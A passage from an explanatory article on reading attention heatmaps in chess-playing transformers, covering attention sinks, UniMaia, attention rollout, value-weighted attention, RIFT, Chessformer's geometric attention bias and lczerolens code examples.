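The softmax function encourages this because a head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no token is useful. If the head spreads its attention evenly, it adds an average of all the values to the query token's vector, which may disturb later computation. Putting nearly all the weight on one token with a very short value vector works better, because the head then adds almost nothing. The first token suits this role because the causal mask allows every query to attend to it.

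A token can become a sink without an extreme score. The prompt with White's queen on f3 has 72 characters, and we again assume that each is a token. If all the scores are equal, every token gets 1.4% of the attention and the 32 pieces together get 44%. If the first token's score is 6.5 higher than the rest, that token gets e⁶·⁵/(e⁶·⁵ + 71), or about 90%, and the pieces together get 4%.

Neither of these heads prefers one piece to another, yet their configuration shares are 44% and 4%. A low share may therefore mean only that the head has a sink.

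The 50% rule can also discard a heatmap that should be kept. Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its attention to the first token and 0.10 to a bishop. If the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and the bishop's has length 5, they contribute vectors of length 0.09 and 0.50. Most of what the head adds comes from the bishop, but the rule would discard the heatmap. The bishop would also look faint on a fixed colour scale.

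Poupart's prompts give a further reason to treat the first token separately. Every prompt starts with the same label, "FEN:", and the causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself. At every layer, its vector is therefore the same for all chess positions, so attention on it can't bring any information about the board to the query.

The two heads in Poupart's table have remainders of 0.13 and 0.04, so neither can have a strong sink in the prompt's opening label. Sinks may be common among the heads that the 50% rule removes, but Poupart doesn't give their totals.

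One proposed remedy is gated attention, which multiplies a head's output by learned factors that can be close to zero. A head can then reduce its contribution without placing its attention weight on a sink.

### Sinks in a chess model that follows instructions

In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) measured attention sinks in a chess model quite different from Poupart's. UniMaia lets a user influence a chess network with written instructions, such as the name of an opening or the rating of the player to imitate. Siu and Istead added a trainable branch alongside a trained Leela Chess Zero network, whose weights they left unchanged. A language model called ChessGPT-base turns the instruction into one vector per token. Each layer of the branch uses cross-attention, in which queries and keys come from different inputs. The queries come from the board's squares and the keys from the instruction's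 tokens.

For each instruction, Siu and Istead averaged a layer's weights over all heads and squares and checked whether the first token had the largest average. They took this approach from work on attention sinks that Xiao and colleagues published in 2023. The results differ sharply between layers:

| Part of the model | Prompts in which the first token has the largest weight |
|---|---|
| Layer 14 | 0% |
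| Layer 2 | About 1% |
| Most other layers | More than 90% |
| Layers 8 and 13 | 100% |
| The policy module, which adjusts the final move probabilities | 100% |

These are shares of prompts, not of attention, so the first token could have the largest weight in every prompt and still receive a modest amount of attention. For example, suppose a layer has 32 heads and the instruction has 60 tokens. If four heads give the first token 90% of their attention and the others spread theirs evenly, the first token averages about 13% and every other token about 1.5%. The layer would count as having a sink in that prompt, although only four of its heads have one.

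Siu and Istead also found that the attention on a given word was nearly the same from every square. They illustrate this with layer 14 and the policy module. Layer 14 never had a sink by their measure, so a sink can't be the whole explanation. A board heatmap of how strongly each square attends to the word "Sicilian" would be almost uniform. If a plotting program stretched the colours to fit the data, a viewer would see some squares responding to the word and others ignoring it, when the real differences are tiny. (Siu and Istead averaged over heads for this illustration, so individual heads may vary more.)

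A part of the model can have a sink and still be active. Siu and Istead measured how much each part changes the original network's computation. The policy module has a sink in every prompt, but it makes its largest changes in the early opening, where an instruction about openings should matter most. The results for the layers partly fit the idea that layers with sinks do little. Layers 0 to 13 make small changes, and layer 14 becomes more influential as the game goes on. But layer 2 almost never has a sink, and its changes are small too. Each measured change also includes the effects of self-attention and a feed-forward network, so the comparison is only a rough guide to what the cross-attention does.

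Attempts to reduce the attention sinks didn't improve the model. Siu and Istead scored each version by its average accuracy on three tasks: following an opening, following general instructions and predicting human moves. Their standard version scored 0.546. Masking the padding tokens, filler added to make prompts the same length, gave 0.541. Adding gated attention, from Qiu and colleagues (2025), lowered the score to 0.496.

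The first drop is too small to mean much, since four runs of an identical set-up ranged from 0.539 to 0.545. The second drop is much larger than that range. In an earlier experiment, a gate in the policy module alone lowered the average from 0.508 to 0.485, while the prediction of human moves improved slightly. These accuracy results don't show whether the gate removed the sinks. They also come from adding gates to a branch around a fixed network, so a model trained with gates from the start might behave differently.

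ChessGPT's tokenizer doesn't add a beginning-of-text token, so the sink in UniMaia is the first token of the instruction rather than a neutral marker. After 1. e4 c5, the instruction "Play the Alapin Sicilian" makes c3 the most likely move, which is correct for that opening. With "Open with the Alapin Sicilian", Nf3 becomes the most likely move and c3 drops to second.

Siu and Istead suggest that sinks may contribute to such instability but say they have not established this. Another possible explanation is their training data, in which about a third of the 2,048 instruction templates start with "Play" and none start with "Open".

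### The remainder can contain the board

Some of the tokens in Dump can carry chess information, so attention to them may not be wasted. The label before the board can't, because the causal mask prevents it from attending to the board. A slash comes after at least one full rank, so its vector can include information about every rank above it. At the slash after `4p3`, for instance, a layer could have stored that this rank has one black pawn, on e5. If the colon after "MOVE" then attends to the slash, it receives information about the pawn, but the heatmap shows nothing on e5. The tokens of "MOVE:" come after the entire FEN and can store a summary of it.

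Transformers can learn to use a token in this way. The pooling token in Poupart's proposed encoding would exist only to collect information from the other tokens, and the model would choose its move from that token's vector. Poupart also has the impression that, in the existing model, the later tokens of a move mostly pool what earlier tokens have already computed, though the post doesn't include an in-depth analysis. These points make it unsafe to assume that a large remainder has nothing to do with the board, though they don't show that the slashes in Poupart's model hold summaries.

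Siu and Istead report that adding a full stop to "Open with the English Opening" can noticeably change UniMaia's move probabilities. ChessGPT-base processes text from left to right, so a full stop at the end should not change the vectors of the earlier words. If the full stop has its own token, the difference must come from that token.

The full stop names no move or opening, but it affected the output, and this could happen in at least two ways. Its vector may contain a summary of the whole instruction that the squares draw on, or the extra token may simply take some attention away from the others. Siu and Istead didn't separate these possibilities.

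A slash's vector can gather more information about the board with each layer, so a remainder of 0.13 in an early head is better evidence of attention away from the board than it would be in a late one.

### A finer grouping

A study could keep Poupart's three totals and also divide them into smaller groups. The table below uses the position with White's queen on f3. The baseline is the share of attention each group would get if every character were a token and attention were spread evenly. The last column shows what the causal mask allows a token's vector to contain in later layers, whether or not the model uses it.

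| Group | In the example | Poupart's group | Baseline | What it can contain about the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces | The 32 letters in the board field | Config | 44% | Its own piece and everything listed before it |
| Empty runs | The nine digits in the board field | Dump | 13% | Its own run and everything listed before it |
| Rank separators | The seven slashes | Dump | 10% | All ranks above it |
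| Side to move | `b` | Meta | 1% | The whole board |
| Castling and en passant | `KQkq` and `-` | Meta | 7% | The whole board |
| Counters | `1` and `2` | Meta | 3% | The whole board |
| First token | `F` | Dump | 1% | Nothing |
| Other prompt text before the board | `EN:` and a space | Dump | 6% | Nothing |
| Prompt text after the board, with the spaces between fields | `MOVE:`, the line break and five spaces | Dump | 15% | The whole board |

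(With GPT-2's tokenizer, spaces usually belong to the token that follows them, so most of them would move to another group.)

Suppose two heads each have 0.60 of their attention in Dump, and the finer grouping shows that one has 0.58 on the first token while the other has 0.58 on the digits. The first head probably has a sink. The second may be locating pieces or checking for open lines, so it is worth examining even though its heatmap fails the 50% rule.

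Some tokens will still fit two groups. A study can split the attention on a token such as `/n` by character or put the token in a separate mixed group. A mixed group is cleaner if there are many such tokens, because its size shows how uncertain the other totals are. When the query is inside the move, the letters and digits of the move so far also need their own group, because they name squares directly and shouldn't be counted with the prompt words.

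Sinks can make every other share look small, so it helps to calculate the configuration share both with and without the first token. If C is the configuration share and s is the weight on the first token, the share without that token is C/(1 − s). A head with 0.90 on the first token, 0.08 on pieces and 0.02 elsewhere has a configuration share of 8%, but pieces receive 80% of the attention that doesn't go to the first token. The colours for this head represent very small weights, but its output may still depend on those pieces, which is worth checking before discarding the head.

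## Choosing the query, the head and the layer

A text model produces thousands of rows of attention weights for one chess position, and each row can become a board heatmap. Poupart's prompt for the position after White's queen moves to f3 has 72 characters. If each character were a token, the smallest GPT-2, with 144 heads, would produce 72 × 144 = 10,368 rows. Whoever draws the heatmap has to pick one row or combine several, and different choices can give very different pictures of the same move.

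### The token that predicts the move

The natural row to draw is the one for the colon after "MOVE", where the model predicts the first letter of the move. The colon can attend to the whole board, and the model has not yet written any part of the move. In *Training GPT-2 on Stockfish Games*, Poupart calls predicting the first letter the crux and would mostly interpret the attention at that step.

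It is easy to pick a row that is off by one, because the row labelled "c" in an attention matrix belongs to the step that produces the "7" after it.

The first letter doesn't always settle the move. In the example position Black has 30 legal moves, and the model played `c7c5`. If each character is a token, the choice narrows like this:

| Query token | Character it produces | Legal moves open before | Legal moves open after |
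|---|---|---|---|
| `:` | `c` | 30 | 2 |
| `c` | `7` | 2 | 2 |
| `7` | `c` | 2 | 2 |
| `c` | `5` | 2 | 1 |

The colon's attention row corresponds to the choice of the c-file. The choice between c5 and c6 comes three characters later, although the model may already have settled it at the colon. If the model had written `f` first, seven moves would have remained, some by the pawn on f7 and some by the bishop on f8. The second character would then have determined the piece. What the first letter refers to also depends on the notation. In PGN shorthand the same pawn move is `c5`, so its first letter refers to the square where the pawn lands.

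From the second character of the move on, the query can also attend to the move's earlier characters. If these later tokens mostly pool earlier results, as Poupart suspects, their attention rows will show little of the board even if the board determined the move. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that attribution methods, which score how much each input token contributed to an output, can give very different scores from one generated token to the next.

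One remedy is to combine the scores across all the generated tokens, so that a square's score includes its influence on earlier characters. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), this did better than reading a single row in all 40 tests, by 11% on average. The tests used two sets of questions with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. A chess move is only a few characters long, so the gain could be smaller for chess.

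### One head or the mean

A single head's heatmap shows weights that the model used, but with 144 heads to choose from, someone looking for a head that attends to the moved pawn will probably find one. If each head's darkest piece were picked at random from the 32 on the board, four or five heads would still have the pawn on c7 as their darkest.

It is also hard to label a head from a single position. Poupart suggests that head 2 in layer 12 focuses on the best-placed pawn of the player to move, which in this position would be the pawn on e5. But e5 is also the only black pawn that has moved, and it is the only piece on its rank, so its letter stands alone between two digits in the FEN. Heatmaps from many positions could show which of these descriptions fits the head.

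Averaging over the heads of a layer removes the need to choose one, but it hides patterns that few heads show. If one of twelve heads puts 0.80 of its attention on c7 and the others each put 0.02 there, the mean is 0.085, which is barely visible on a fixed colour scale.

The mean over heads can also show combinations that no single head has. If one head attends to the queen on f3 and another to the pawn on f7, the averaged board is dark on both squares. A chess player will see the queen's attack on the pawn, although no head attended to both. The mean also counts every head equally, regardless of what each one adds to the residual stream. A grid of small boards, one per head and all on the same colour scale, takes up more space but shows which squares each head attends to.

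### What a token contains after the first layer

After the first layer, the vector at a square's token can also hold information from tokens listed earlier, so a head in a late layer that gives a large weight to f7 may be collecting information about the king on e8.

The causal mask lets each token receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. FEN lists f7 before f3, so no layer can write the queen's attack into the vector at f7. Only the queen's token or a later one can combine information about both pieces. A late head that collects information about the weak pawn on f7 may therefore have to attend to f3.

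Likewise, for any pair of pieces, only the vector at the one that comes later in the string can contain information about both. White's pieces usually come later, so information about attacks between the two sides should tend to collect on White's half of the board or in the text after it. The vector at a8, the first square listed, can never contain information about any other piece. Heatmaps from late layers may therefore favour the lower ranks because FEN lists them last, and a player couldn't tell from the picture that this was the cause.

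### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout as a way to trace late attention back to the input tokens. It needs nothing but the attention weights:

1. In each layer, average the attention matrices of all heads.
2. Add the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and divide everything by 2.
3. Multiply the resulting matrices, with the last layer on the left and the first layer on the right.
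4. Take the row of the query token. An alignment can then put it on the board like any other row.

The identity matrix represents the residual stream, so rollout treats half of each new vector as coming from the same position and half from attention.

Take a model with three tokens and two layers, with the third token as the query. The rows of layer 1 are [1, 0, 0], [0.8, 0.2, 0] and [0.5, 0.3, 0.2], and the last row of layer 2 is [0.1, 0.8, 0.1]. After step 2, the rows of layer 1 become [1, 0, 0], [0.4, 0.6, 0] and [0.25, 0.15, 0.6], and the last row of layer 2 becomes [0.05, 0.4, 0.55]. Multiplying gives:

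- Token 1: 0.05 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.25 = 0.3475
- Token 2: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.15 = 0.3225
- Token 3: 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33

The raw row gives token 2 a weight of 0.8 and token 1 a weight of 0.1, while rollout scores token 1 slightly higher than token 2. Each product in the sums is one route through the layers. Token 1 gets most of its score from indirect routes, including 0.16 through token 2, which attended heavily to token 1 in the first layer.

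Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with a placeholder, measured how much the prediction changed, and compared the resulting ranking of the words with the ranking by attention. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. But it was 0.69 for raw attention in the first layer, so using that layer would have worked almost as well as rollout. On a second model, which classifies the sentiment of film reviews, they compared the attention rankings with rankings by gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input. The correlation there was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

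Rollout ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and it assumes that attention and the residual stream contribute equally in every layer. All its numbers are positive, so it can't represent two contributions that cancel each other. It also ignores the model's output. The documentation of PyHealth, a software library for medical models, describes rollout as independent of any target class. For chess, this means that the heatmap at the colon is the same whether we want to explain why the model played c7c5 or why it didn't play b8c6.

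Gradients can make a heatmap specific to one output. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) combines them with relevance scores for each head. The 2026 work on faithfulness evaluation includes a version for models that write one token at a time. This version computes new scores for each next token.

### Weighting attention by the value vectors

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) accounts for the values, which attention weights leave out. For each key token, a head adds α f(x) to the query's vector, where α is the attention weight and x is the key token's vector. The function f(x) = (xWᵛ + bᵛ)Wᴼ turns x into a value and then applies the head's output matrix. The paper measures each key token's contribution by the length of the whole product, ‖α f(x)‖, instead of by α alone.

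Suppose a head gives the pawn on e5 a weight of 0.6 and the pawn on c7 a weight of 0.1. If f(x) has length 0.5 for e5 and length 4 for c7, multiplying each length by its weight gives contributions of length 0.30 and 0.40. An ordinary heatmap would show e5 six times as dark as c7, although c7 adds the longer vector.

These invented lengths are plausible. Kobayashi and colleagues studied BERT, a language model without a causal mask, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. In the head with the most variation, vector lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. BERT's separator tokens received large weights but had short vectors, so they contributed little. Frequent words also tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones. A chess model might likewise give pawns short vectors, because "p" and "P" are the most common piece letters in FEN. Ordinary heatmaps would then overstate the attention to pawns.

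The measure also did better than raw weights at matching German words with their English translations, a task with known answers. A program can draw the measure on a board by replacing the weights in b = aM with the lengths. The lengths don't sum to 1, so a configuration share has to be calculated as a fraction of their total.

Vector length does not measure direction. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, and a long vector can push the output towards tokens unrelated to the move. The measure also covers only one layer at a time, so a contribution from the c7 token in a late layer may still contain information from squares listed before it. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) addresses this problem by using vector contributions to build a measure of mixing across layers.

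### Evidence from current language models

Abnar and Zuidema used models without a causal mask, and warned that a causal mask would bias rollout towards early tokens. Early tokens have more routes to the query, because their information can pass through every token in between. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that with attention alone, the information at every token converges on the first token as layers are added, regardless of content. A FEN prompt lists Black's back rank first, so the bias would favour those squares.

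The residual stream works against this, but rollout's fixed half turns out to be a poor estimate of it. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured attention's share in each layer instead:

λ = (‖after‖ + ‖update‖ − ‖before‖) / (2‖after‖)

Here "before" and "after" are the residual stream on either side of the attention step, and "update" is what attention adds. If "before" has length 10, "update" has length 2 and "after" has length 11, the share is 3/22, or about 14%.

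Herasimchyk and colleagues then used gradients to measure the influence of each position in the text, and compared the results with rollout's predictions. They tested 30 combinations of model and dataset, using ten models that included versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They measured error as the average distance the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the text's length. This error fell from 0.60 with the fixed half to 0.09 with measured shares.

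This is strong evidence against the fixed half, but it concerns averages over many texts, so it doesn't show whether the tenth token mattered in one particular prompt. The measured influence was often highest at both ends of the text. In Poupart's prompt, the move counters and the label come at the end, so the boost for recent tokens would mostly go to tokens outside the board.

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, tested Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models on 576 individual prompts, each a short text with a question that has a one-token answer. In one task, the prompt lists records such as "river: M" and asks for the letter that belongs to a key. For each of twelve tokens in a prompt, they swapped the token for a similar one and measured how much the answer's score changed.

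Rollout's rank correlation with these effects ranged from about 0.03 to 0.37 across nine sets of prompts. The effects of two different random swaps of the same token correlated at 0.59 to 0.71, so noise explains only part of rollout's low correlation. Rollout's scores depended mostly on a token's position in the text, though the measured effects hardly depended on it.

The paper's own method, also called RIFT, scores a token by its best single route to the answer instead of adding up all the routes. It uses the same matrices as rollout and gives each link a length of 1 divided by its weight, so a link with weight 0.01 has length 100. The score is 1 divided by the total length of the shortest route. Its correlations were 0.52 to 0.68. A simpler score also beat rollout in all nine sets. It takes the answer row from each layer's head average and keeps the highest weight that each token receives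 in any layer. Its correlations were roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

The three-token example shows how much the method matters:

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention in layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Rollout without a residual stream | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Rollout with attention's share at 50% | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Rollout with attention's share at 10% | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
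| RIFT (does not sum to 1) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Each token comes first in at least one row of the table, and all five rows use the same attention weights.

When Jin and colleagues added the lengths of value vectors to RIFT, the results on the invented records stayed about the same, and those on Wikipedia passages got slightly worse. Multiplying gradients by the input reached only 0.18 to 0.33 on the invented records. These results show that adding information to a measure doesn't guarantee a better ranking, but they don't rule out value weighting for a single head, which is what Kobayashi and colleagues designed it for.

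Chess may be harder for RIFT than these tasks, whose answers mostly depended on one record or one word. For the token that held the answer, the best route was a single jump to the answer position in at least 94% of prompts. A checkmate by a rook depends on the rook, the king and every empty square between the rook and its target. A score based on single routes ranks those squares one at a time and may not show that they only matter together.

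The jumps also matter for the choice of layer. In both of the smaller Qwen3 models, they clustered at layer 20 of 28 on the invented records. The answer position may collect its information there, in which case a heatmap of the last layer would show a step after the decisive one. Jin and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, since they did not intervene on layer 20. It is still a reason not to default to the last layer, which people often choose because it is closest to the output.

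### A rollout heatmap for chess

Researchers have already applied rollout to chess. *ROOK* (Rahn, Jitsev and Sun, 2025), a research note for the open AI research organisation LAION, describes ROOK-CLF-9M, a chess model that reproduces one of Ruoss and colleagues' smaller experiments. The model has 9 million parameters and was trained on 40 million positions. It finds the correct move in 49% of test positions, compared with about 55% for the original.

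Its design removes two of the choices discussed above. According to the model card, *ROOK-CLF-9M* by Rahn, Jitsev and Sun, the input is the fixed-length FEN with one token per square, followed by a special token at the end. From the vector at that last token, the model picks one of 1,968 possible moves in a single step. There is only one natural query, no later characters, and no token that covers several squares. (The card's code also gives the halfmove clock a third character, which would explain the 77 tokens in Ruoss and colleagues' format.)

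The browser demo, *ROOK-CLF-9M Chess Analysis* by Rahn, Jitsev and Sun, shades the board by rollout from each square to this decision token. A slider selects one of the eight layers, and the user can click on any of that layer's eight heads or return to the mean. The demo also draws the strongest attention paths, includes an occlusion map made by masking parts of the input, and has a logit lens, which shows the moves the model would choose if it stopped after each layer. The logit lens could help the user choose a layer. If the preferred move stops changing after layer 5, for example, heads in layers 6 to 8 are less likely to explain it.

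The model card describes a Llama model and mentions no change to its usual causal mask, so the bias towards early tokens should apply. If every head spread its attention evenly over the tokens that the mask allows, rollout with eight layers, 78 tokens and the fixed half would give 33% of the total to a8 and 72% to Black's back rank as a whole. White's back rank would get less than 1%.

A trained model's heads don't spread their attention evenly, so the demo's heatmaps will look different, but the calculation gives a baseline for comparison. A dark a8 corner could be caused by the method rather than the rook. Dividing each square's score by its even-attention score would be one way to make the correction Abnar and Zuidema recommended for models with a causal mask.

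An attention sink could also darken the same corner. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) notes that sinks form mostly at the first token, which in ROOK-CLF-9M's input is the square a8 rather than part of a label.

The research note and the model card report how often the model finds the right move, but neither analyzes its attention. The demo page explains what the rollout display computes but gives no evidence that the shaded squares are the ones that affect the move. Its developers describe the interpretability part as work in progress. Testing this wouldn't require training a new model, because the download page, *ROOK-CLF-9m* by jrahn, provides the weights, the tokenizer and the model code.

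## Models that give every square its own token

A square-token model receives one vector per square instead of text, so nobody has to work out which token stands for which square. The shades on the board show the attention weights directly.

The facts in FEN's later fields have no separate tokens. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, each square's vector has 112 numbers, of which 96 record the square's present and past pieces. The other 16 record information such as castling rights, repetitions and the time since the last capture or pawn move. All attention therefore falls on the board, so there is no share on metadata or other tokens to report. The model also has no causal mask, so any square can attend to any other, regardless of their order.

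In a head's 64 by 64 grid of weights, the row for f3 shows which squares f3 attends to, and the column for f3 shows which squares attend to f3. The column's entries come from 64 different rows, so they don't have to sum to 1. The row and column can look quite different.

Drawing a heatmap still requires choosing a query square, because these models have no equivalent of the colon after "MOVE". They score a move from the final vectors at its start and end squares, so the natural query squares for c7c5 are c7 and c5, at least in the last layer. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers of 24 heads and 64 possible query squares, so one position gives 15 × 24 × 64 = 23,040 possible heatmaps, more than twice as many as the GPT-2 prompt.

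### What one token per square leaves unsolved

An attention weight on f7 points to the right square, but the vector at f7 may hold information about other squares. In some networks this is true even in the first layer. *Transformer Progress* (2024), a blog post from the Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) team, reports that the first layer's attention maps suggested that layer was doing little. The team therefore designed two later networks, BT3 and BT4, to add information about the entire board to each square's vector before any attention takes place.

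The past positions in each vector cause a similar problem. An empty square may attract attention because a piece has just left it. The history does affect predictions. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict human moves. Accuracy was 55.4% with the past seven positions and 54.0% without them.

Attention sinks are also harder to recognise. In a text model, the sink is often a token outside the board, but a square-token model can put unused weight only on squares. In layer 12 of BT4, about half the heads attend to b2, b4 and a3. The Leela team says this choice looks arbitrary and suggests that the squares may store information about the whole board and pass it on. The squares could also be sinks, but the team's post tests neither idea. In both cases, a heatmap would make the queenside look important to the position.

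The attention weights still leave out the values. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed BT4 using units that combine weights and values, and found units with similar functions in several layers. One head's heatmap may therefore show only part of a calculation.

### Heads that follow a piece's move

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* reports that most heads in its largest model, which has 15 layers of 32 heads, specialise in the movement of one type of piece. A bishop head attends to squares that are a bishop's move from the query square, and other heads do the same for knights, rooks and kings. Lc0 describes most of BT4's heads in the same way and also includes pawn heads. Neither source gives a count. Jenner and colleagues sorted the heads of their network by hand and found 78 out of 360 for knights, bishops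 and rooks. "Most" may therefore be too strong for their network, although they didn't count king and pawn heads.

Such heads make sense for chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), a draft blog post, points out that information about a bishop is likely to matter to the squares it could reach.

In the 2024 model, however, these heads keep their pattern even when the piece they specialise in is no longer on the board. The way the model represents position offers a likely explanation. It learns two extra vectors for every pair of squares i and j, which we can call p and r, and adds them to the query and the key:

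score = (query + p)·(key + r)/√d

Multiplying out the brackets gives four products. The product p·r depends only on the two squares, so it is the same in every position. If it is large for squares on a shared diagonal, the head will tend to attend along diagonals with or without a bishop. (The paper doesn't measure the four products separately.)

A clean diagonal on a heatmap may therefore show only the geometry that a head has learned, rather than anything it has detected in this position. For the position with White's queen on f3, a bishop head's heatmap with f3 as the query square would show a diagonal running through b7 to a8. The head would probably show nearly the same diagonal if the queen were still on d1 and f3 were empty, so the diagonal may not mean that the head has detected the queen's attack on the b7 pawn, even though a chess player would see that attack in the heatmap.

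One remedy is to average the head's heatmaps for that query square over many positions and subtract the average from the heatmap for the current position. If b7 has a weight of 0.12 in the current position and 0.11 on average, only 0.01 is specific to that position.

A head with a fixed pattern can still be useful to the model, since its values depend on what is on each square. The bishop head can bring f3 information about a black pawn on b7 in one position and about an empty b7 in another, even though the weights, and therefore the heatmap, are the same in both.

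Other heads in the 2024 model do respond to the pieces. Head 3 in layer 1 always attends to the opponent's queen, and head 14 in layer 15 spreads its attention roughly evenly over all the opponent's pieces. Head 2 in layer 11 attends to pieces that can move to the query square. The paper reports heads with this pattern only in the second half of the layers, which suggests they rely on information about piece movement from earlier layers.

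A similar head in BT4, head 4 in layer 10, attends to the opponent's pieces that can move to the query square, but it makes mistakes. In one position, it attended from f6 to a black knight on d4, which can't reach f6 in one move. The Lc0 team suspects that the vector at f6 records that a black knight and a black bishop can move there, and that the head then attends to any black knight or bishop that is a knight's, bishop's or rook's move away. The knight on d4 fits this rule of thumb because it shares a diagonal with f6.

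### Geometric Attention Bias

The 2024 model learned one set of geometric vectors for all positions. Chessformer, the 2026 design, instead calculates a new geometric pattern for each position, using a method called Geometric Attention Bias. Monroe and colleagues used the design for Maia-3, a family of networks that imitate human players, and for Leela-CF, a network for the Leela engine. In the largest Maia-3, each layer goes through these steps:

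1. Shorten each square's vector to 32 numbers and join the results into one list of 64 × 32 = 2,048 numbers.
2. Compress the list to 128 numbers that summarise the whole board.
3. Calculate 128 mixing weights for each head from this summary.
4. Take 128 templates, each a 64 by 64 grid with a number for every pair of squares. For each head, multiply the templates by its mixing weights and add them up to get a single grid, G.
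5. Add G to the head's ordinary scores before the softmax.

The formula for the head becomes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + G) V

The whole network shares the templates, but each head mixes them differently. Lc0 described the same procedure in 2024 under the name "smolgen".

The ordinary scores, QKᵀ/√d, form the content part, and G forms the geometric part. Adding two scores before a softmax has the effect of multiplying, so a square gets the most weight when both parts favour it. Monroe and colleagues give an example with White's rook on c1 as the query square. The content part highlights important pieces, the geometric part highlights squares a rook's move away, and together they point to a pinned black knight on c5. The scores below are invented:

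| Key square | Content score | Geometric score | Sum | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The knight on c5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.78 |
| An important piece that is not a rook's move away | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.10 |
| An empty square on the c-file | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Any other empty square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

(The weights add up to 0.99 because of rounding.) An ordinary heatmap shows only the last column, so the important piece and the empty square on the c-file have the same shade, although the head attends to them for different reasons. Drawing the two parts on separate boards shows the difference.

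Monroe and colleagues measured how the two parts behave in Maia-3, using 30,000 positions from online games. They compared rows of the attention maps by correlation:

| Comparison | Geometric part | Content part |
|---|---|---|
| Same query square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Same position, different query squares | 0.005 | 0.816 |

The geometric part depends mostly on the query square, while the content part depends mostly on the chess position. In a given position, the content part tends to highlight the same squares for c7 and c5, so most of the difference between their heatmaps is likely to be geometric.

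These figures are averages over all heads, and correlation doesn't depend on the size of the scores. A geometric part with tiny scores would have the same correlations as one that dominates the softmax, so the table doesn't show how much each part contributes to the final weights.

The geometric part can also change with the position. In head 11 of layer 14 of Leela-CF, it covers many kinds of movement in the opening but concentrates on king moves late in the game. It is therefore not safe to assume that Chessformer's patterns are fixed like those of the 2024 model. A king-shaped pattern in this head may only reflect the stage of the game, since the king becomes more active in most endgames.

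### The evidence for interpretability

Monroe and colleagues claim that their design makes a network easier to interpret, because its attention and internal activity both belong to particular squares. Their evidence comes from the attention measurements and from a transcoder, a second network they trained to reproduce the output of Maia-3's feed-forward layers with units that are mostly inactive. For each unit, called a feature, they looked at the squares and positions where it was most active and described what these had in common.

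Many features match chess ideas. One responds to an enemy knight that a bishop has pinned, another to squares where a knight could give check. The transcoder has 8,192 features, and Monroe and colleagues annotated the first 20 from each of two layers. Of these 40, they marked six as not interpretable and one more as not fully interpretable.

The order of the features is arbitrary, so this is a reasonable sample of the two layers, but not of the whole network, because the researchers chose these layers partly for being easy to interpret. Some of the descriptions are also loose; one feature stands for either a rook in the corner or a possible move by a central pawn.

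The square-token design clearly helps locate a feature, and Monroe and colleagues report that some features made sense only once they knew which square was active. But they didn't run the same analysis on a network with a different input format, so they have not shown that their design makes features more interpretable overall. They call their interpretability results preliminary. The features also come from the feed-forward layers, so a board shaded by one of them is not an attention heatmap.

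The evidence that geometry improves play is stronger. Monroe and colleagues trained small networks that differed mainly in how they represented the positions of squares. The one with Geometric Attention Bias played 83 Elo points better than one that learned a single vector per square, and 43 points better than one with a fixed bias for each distance and direction.

### Drawing a heatmap with lczerolens

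The Python library lczerolens can draw these heatmaps for Leela networks. The example notebook, lczerolens' *Visualise Heatmaps*, loads a network with 15 layers of 24 heads, sets up a position from its FEN and runs the network once. It stores the softmax output of every layer as an array of 24 heads by 64 query squares by 64 key squares. The user then picks a layer, a head and a query square. In shortened form, the last step is:

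```python
weights = cache["encoder9/mha/QK/softmax"][0, 5]
board.render_heatmap(weights[chess.F3])
```

This code draws a heatmap for layer 9, head 5, with f3 as the query square. A white knight stands on f3 in the example, but the code would also work for an empty square. The softmax output includes the geometric scores, so the heatmap doesn't separate geometry from content.

Indices are easy to get wrong because numbering conventions differ. The library counts layers and heads from 0, while the 2024 paper counts layers from 1, so layer 9 in the library is layer 10 in the paper. Squares are numbered from a1 upwards, starting at 0, which makes f3 number 21. In the fixed-length FEN format, which starts at a8, token 21 is f6.

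Leela networks also receive the board from the point of view of the player to move. The notebook's example has White to move, so this doesn't affect it. With Black to move, the token that otherwise represents f3 may represent a different square. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* describes the change as a flip, which would make that square f6 if only the ranks are reversed, while Jenner and colleagues describe a rotation, which would make it c6. Anyone drawing heatmaps for Black should first test the code on a position with a single, easily recognised piece.

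### The same position at different ratings

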